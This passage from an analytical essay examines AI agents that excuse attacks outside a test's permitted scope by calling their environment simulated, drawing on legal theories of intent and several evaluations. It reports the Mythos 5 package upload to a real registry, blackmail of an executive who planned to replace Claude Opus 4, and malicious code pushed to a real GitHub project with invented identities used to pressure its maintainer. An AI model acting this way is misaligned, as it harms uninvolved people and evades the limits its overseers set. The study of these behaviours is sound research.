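With *p* = 0.05, this is positive only if the harm counts for less than 19 times as much as the flag, and with *p* = 0.01 the limit is 99 times. A person who put the risk at 5% and uploaded the package anyway would be treating an attack on strangers' computers as less than 19 times as bad as losing an exercise. Lowering the estimate when asked about it makes the decision look better but doesn't make anyone safer. So even if Mythos 5's 5% estimate was honest, it would be a poor excuse for uploading the package.

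### Attributing intent without a guilty mind

Gervais and Nay think courts don't have to decide whether an AI system really has intentions. They regard legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility rather than a report on somebody's mind. In a 1954 American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because it judged him by how his words and conduct appeared to the buyer. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds.

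They propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque its workings are, and how risky the setting is. To illustrate persistence, they describe 50 trials in which an AI agent had to build a piece of server software while things kept going wrong. The agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal.

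By these standards, Mythos 5's conduct looks highly intentional, because it chose its own route to the flag and kept to it through hundreds of failures. It would have persisted in the same way, though, whether it took the registry for real or simulated. The factors support saying that it intended to upload the package, but they were not designed to show whether it intended to attack a real registry and cannot settle that question.

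For criminal law, Gervais and Nay reject attributing a guilty mind to an AI system, because punishment presupposes someone it makes sense to blame. They would look instead at the people who deployed it. Releasing a system while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk may be reckless, and declining to test it under stress may count as wilful blindness. In this case, the important mistake of fact may be the companies' own. According to the July report, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines had internet access, and careful checks beforehand or live monitoring could have revealed it. If so, a court would be more likely to ask whether the companies were negligent than whether they were reckless.

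This approach may serve courts well, since they have to decide who bears a loss whatever the truth about machine minds. But it leaves open whether the model literally intended to enter a real system. To settle that, we need to know what function its talk of a simulation served.

### When a model says the scenario isn't real

Such talk may not always have the same effect. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Claude Opus 4 acted as an email assistant at an invented company. It discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked it to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

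For the 2026 results, by contrast, Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of these harmful runs it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

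The thought "this isn't real" can accompany restraint in one exercise and an attack in another, probably because it suggests different things in the two settings. An assistant that suspects its character is being tested has a reason to behave well, because somebody may be judging it. A model instructed to break into something has a reason to go ahead if it thinks that only invented companies will be harmed.

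Neither comparison shows that the statement caused the behaviour. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the behaviour. For example, a model already inclined to attack might look for a reason to call its target simulated. The experiment in which Anthropic wrote the research model's first sentence is better evidence, because the researchers chose the statement. It shows that such a statement can control what a model does, but not that Mythos 5's own statements did.

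### Sincere error, motivated error or indifference

Mythos 5 may have been sincerely mistaken, may have believed what suited its task, or may not have cared whether its targets were real.

One reason to think the error was sincere is that the prompt described the setting as a simulation. Mythos 5 had also trained largely in simulated environments. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The model may have been sincere, and it was right that it was in a simulation. A model with this history may assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Unlike in the last section's experiments, where the prompt permitted cheating, the model here seems to have given itself permission.

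Sincere error also explains why the flat statement about the public internet stopped the upload. It doesn't easily explain why weaker evidence had no clear effect on the model's actions, because someone who refrains from attacking real systems should become more cautious as a system becomes more likely to be real. The added evidence may have changed only the model's wording and not its confidence, and the low rate at which it acknowledged real-world impact supports this. But in that case its statements are a poor guide to its beliefs, and most of the argument for sincere error depends on those statements.

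Motivated error fits more of the results. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm most often before it had put much work into its plan, and when pressed, it tended to withdraw its admissions rather than stop. Even after the flat statement, it sometimes looked for a simulated way to reach the same goal. The research model behaved similarly. When it was shown unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began looking for others that might be simulated.

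But the text already in the transcript may explain much of this without any motive. A language model tends to continue in keeping with the text before it, so after a few hundred passages that call the internet simulated, it is likely to write another. The answers also changed when the system shortened the transcript to make room. The rate at which the model acknowledged real-world impact fell after the first shortening, then jumped from near zero to about 40% after the second, although its task was the same. The evidence is therefore mixed.

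One could test whether a model calls a system simulated because that belief suits its task by making the opposite belief suit the task instead. Suppose the flag counted only if the model took it from a live system with the owner's written consent, and the transcript contained that consent. If the model believes what suits its task, it should then read the same certificates and domain names as signs of a real system. If it merely tends to assume a simulation, or to repeat itself, it should keep calling the system simulated.

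Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise equally often whatever the evidence, and the simplest explanation is that it didn't care whether the systems were real. In five places it also responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way, though never when considering a harmful step. But it didn't ignore the flat statement, as an agent that didn't care at all would have.

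A different incident points more strongly to indifference. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a break-in exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. In reruns from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began this attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

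The institute also found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, often while acknowledging that it might do harm. This is hard to reconcile with the reruns in which one plain sentence stopped the upload to PyPI. Differences in the prompts or in how far the attack had progressed may explain the discrepancy. But the institute's finding shows that Mythos 5 does not reliably stop once it knows its target is real.

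No single explanation fits all the models. The best explanation for Mythos 5 is that it gave some weight to not harming real people, but usually too little to make it abandon a task, and that its biased reading of the evidence let it avoid choosing between the task and those people. Opus 4.7 probably did believe that it had permission, but was careless in believing it. The research model made a real effort to find out whether its environment was simulated, then trusted a convenient answer.

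This also affects what Mythos 5 can have intended. A hunter who intends to shoot a stag lowers his gun when he learns that the shape behind the leaves may well be a man. If he keeps aiming, he intends to shoot whatever is there, and it would be misleading to say he was only after a stag. In most of the tests, Mythos 5 acted like the hunter who keeps aiming. It constantly described the registry as simulated, but that description did little to limit what it would attack. If the model had an intention, it was to publish the package on the registry it could reach, whether or not that registry was real.
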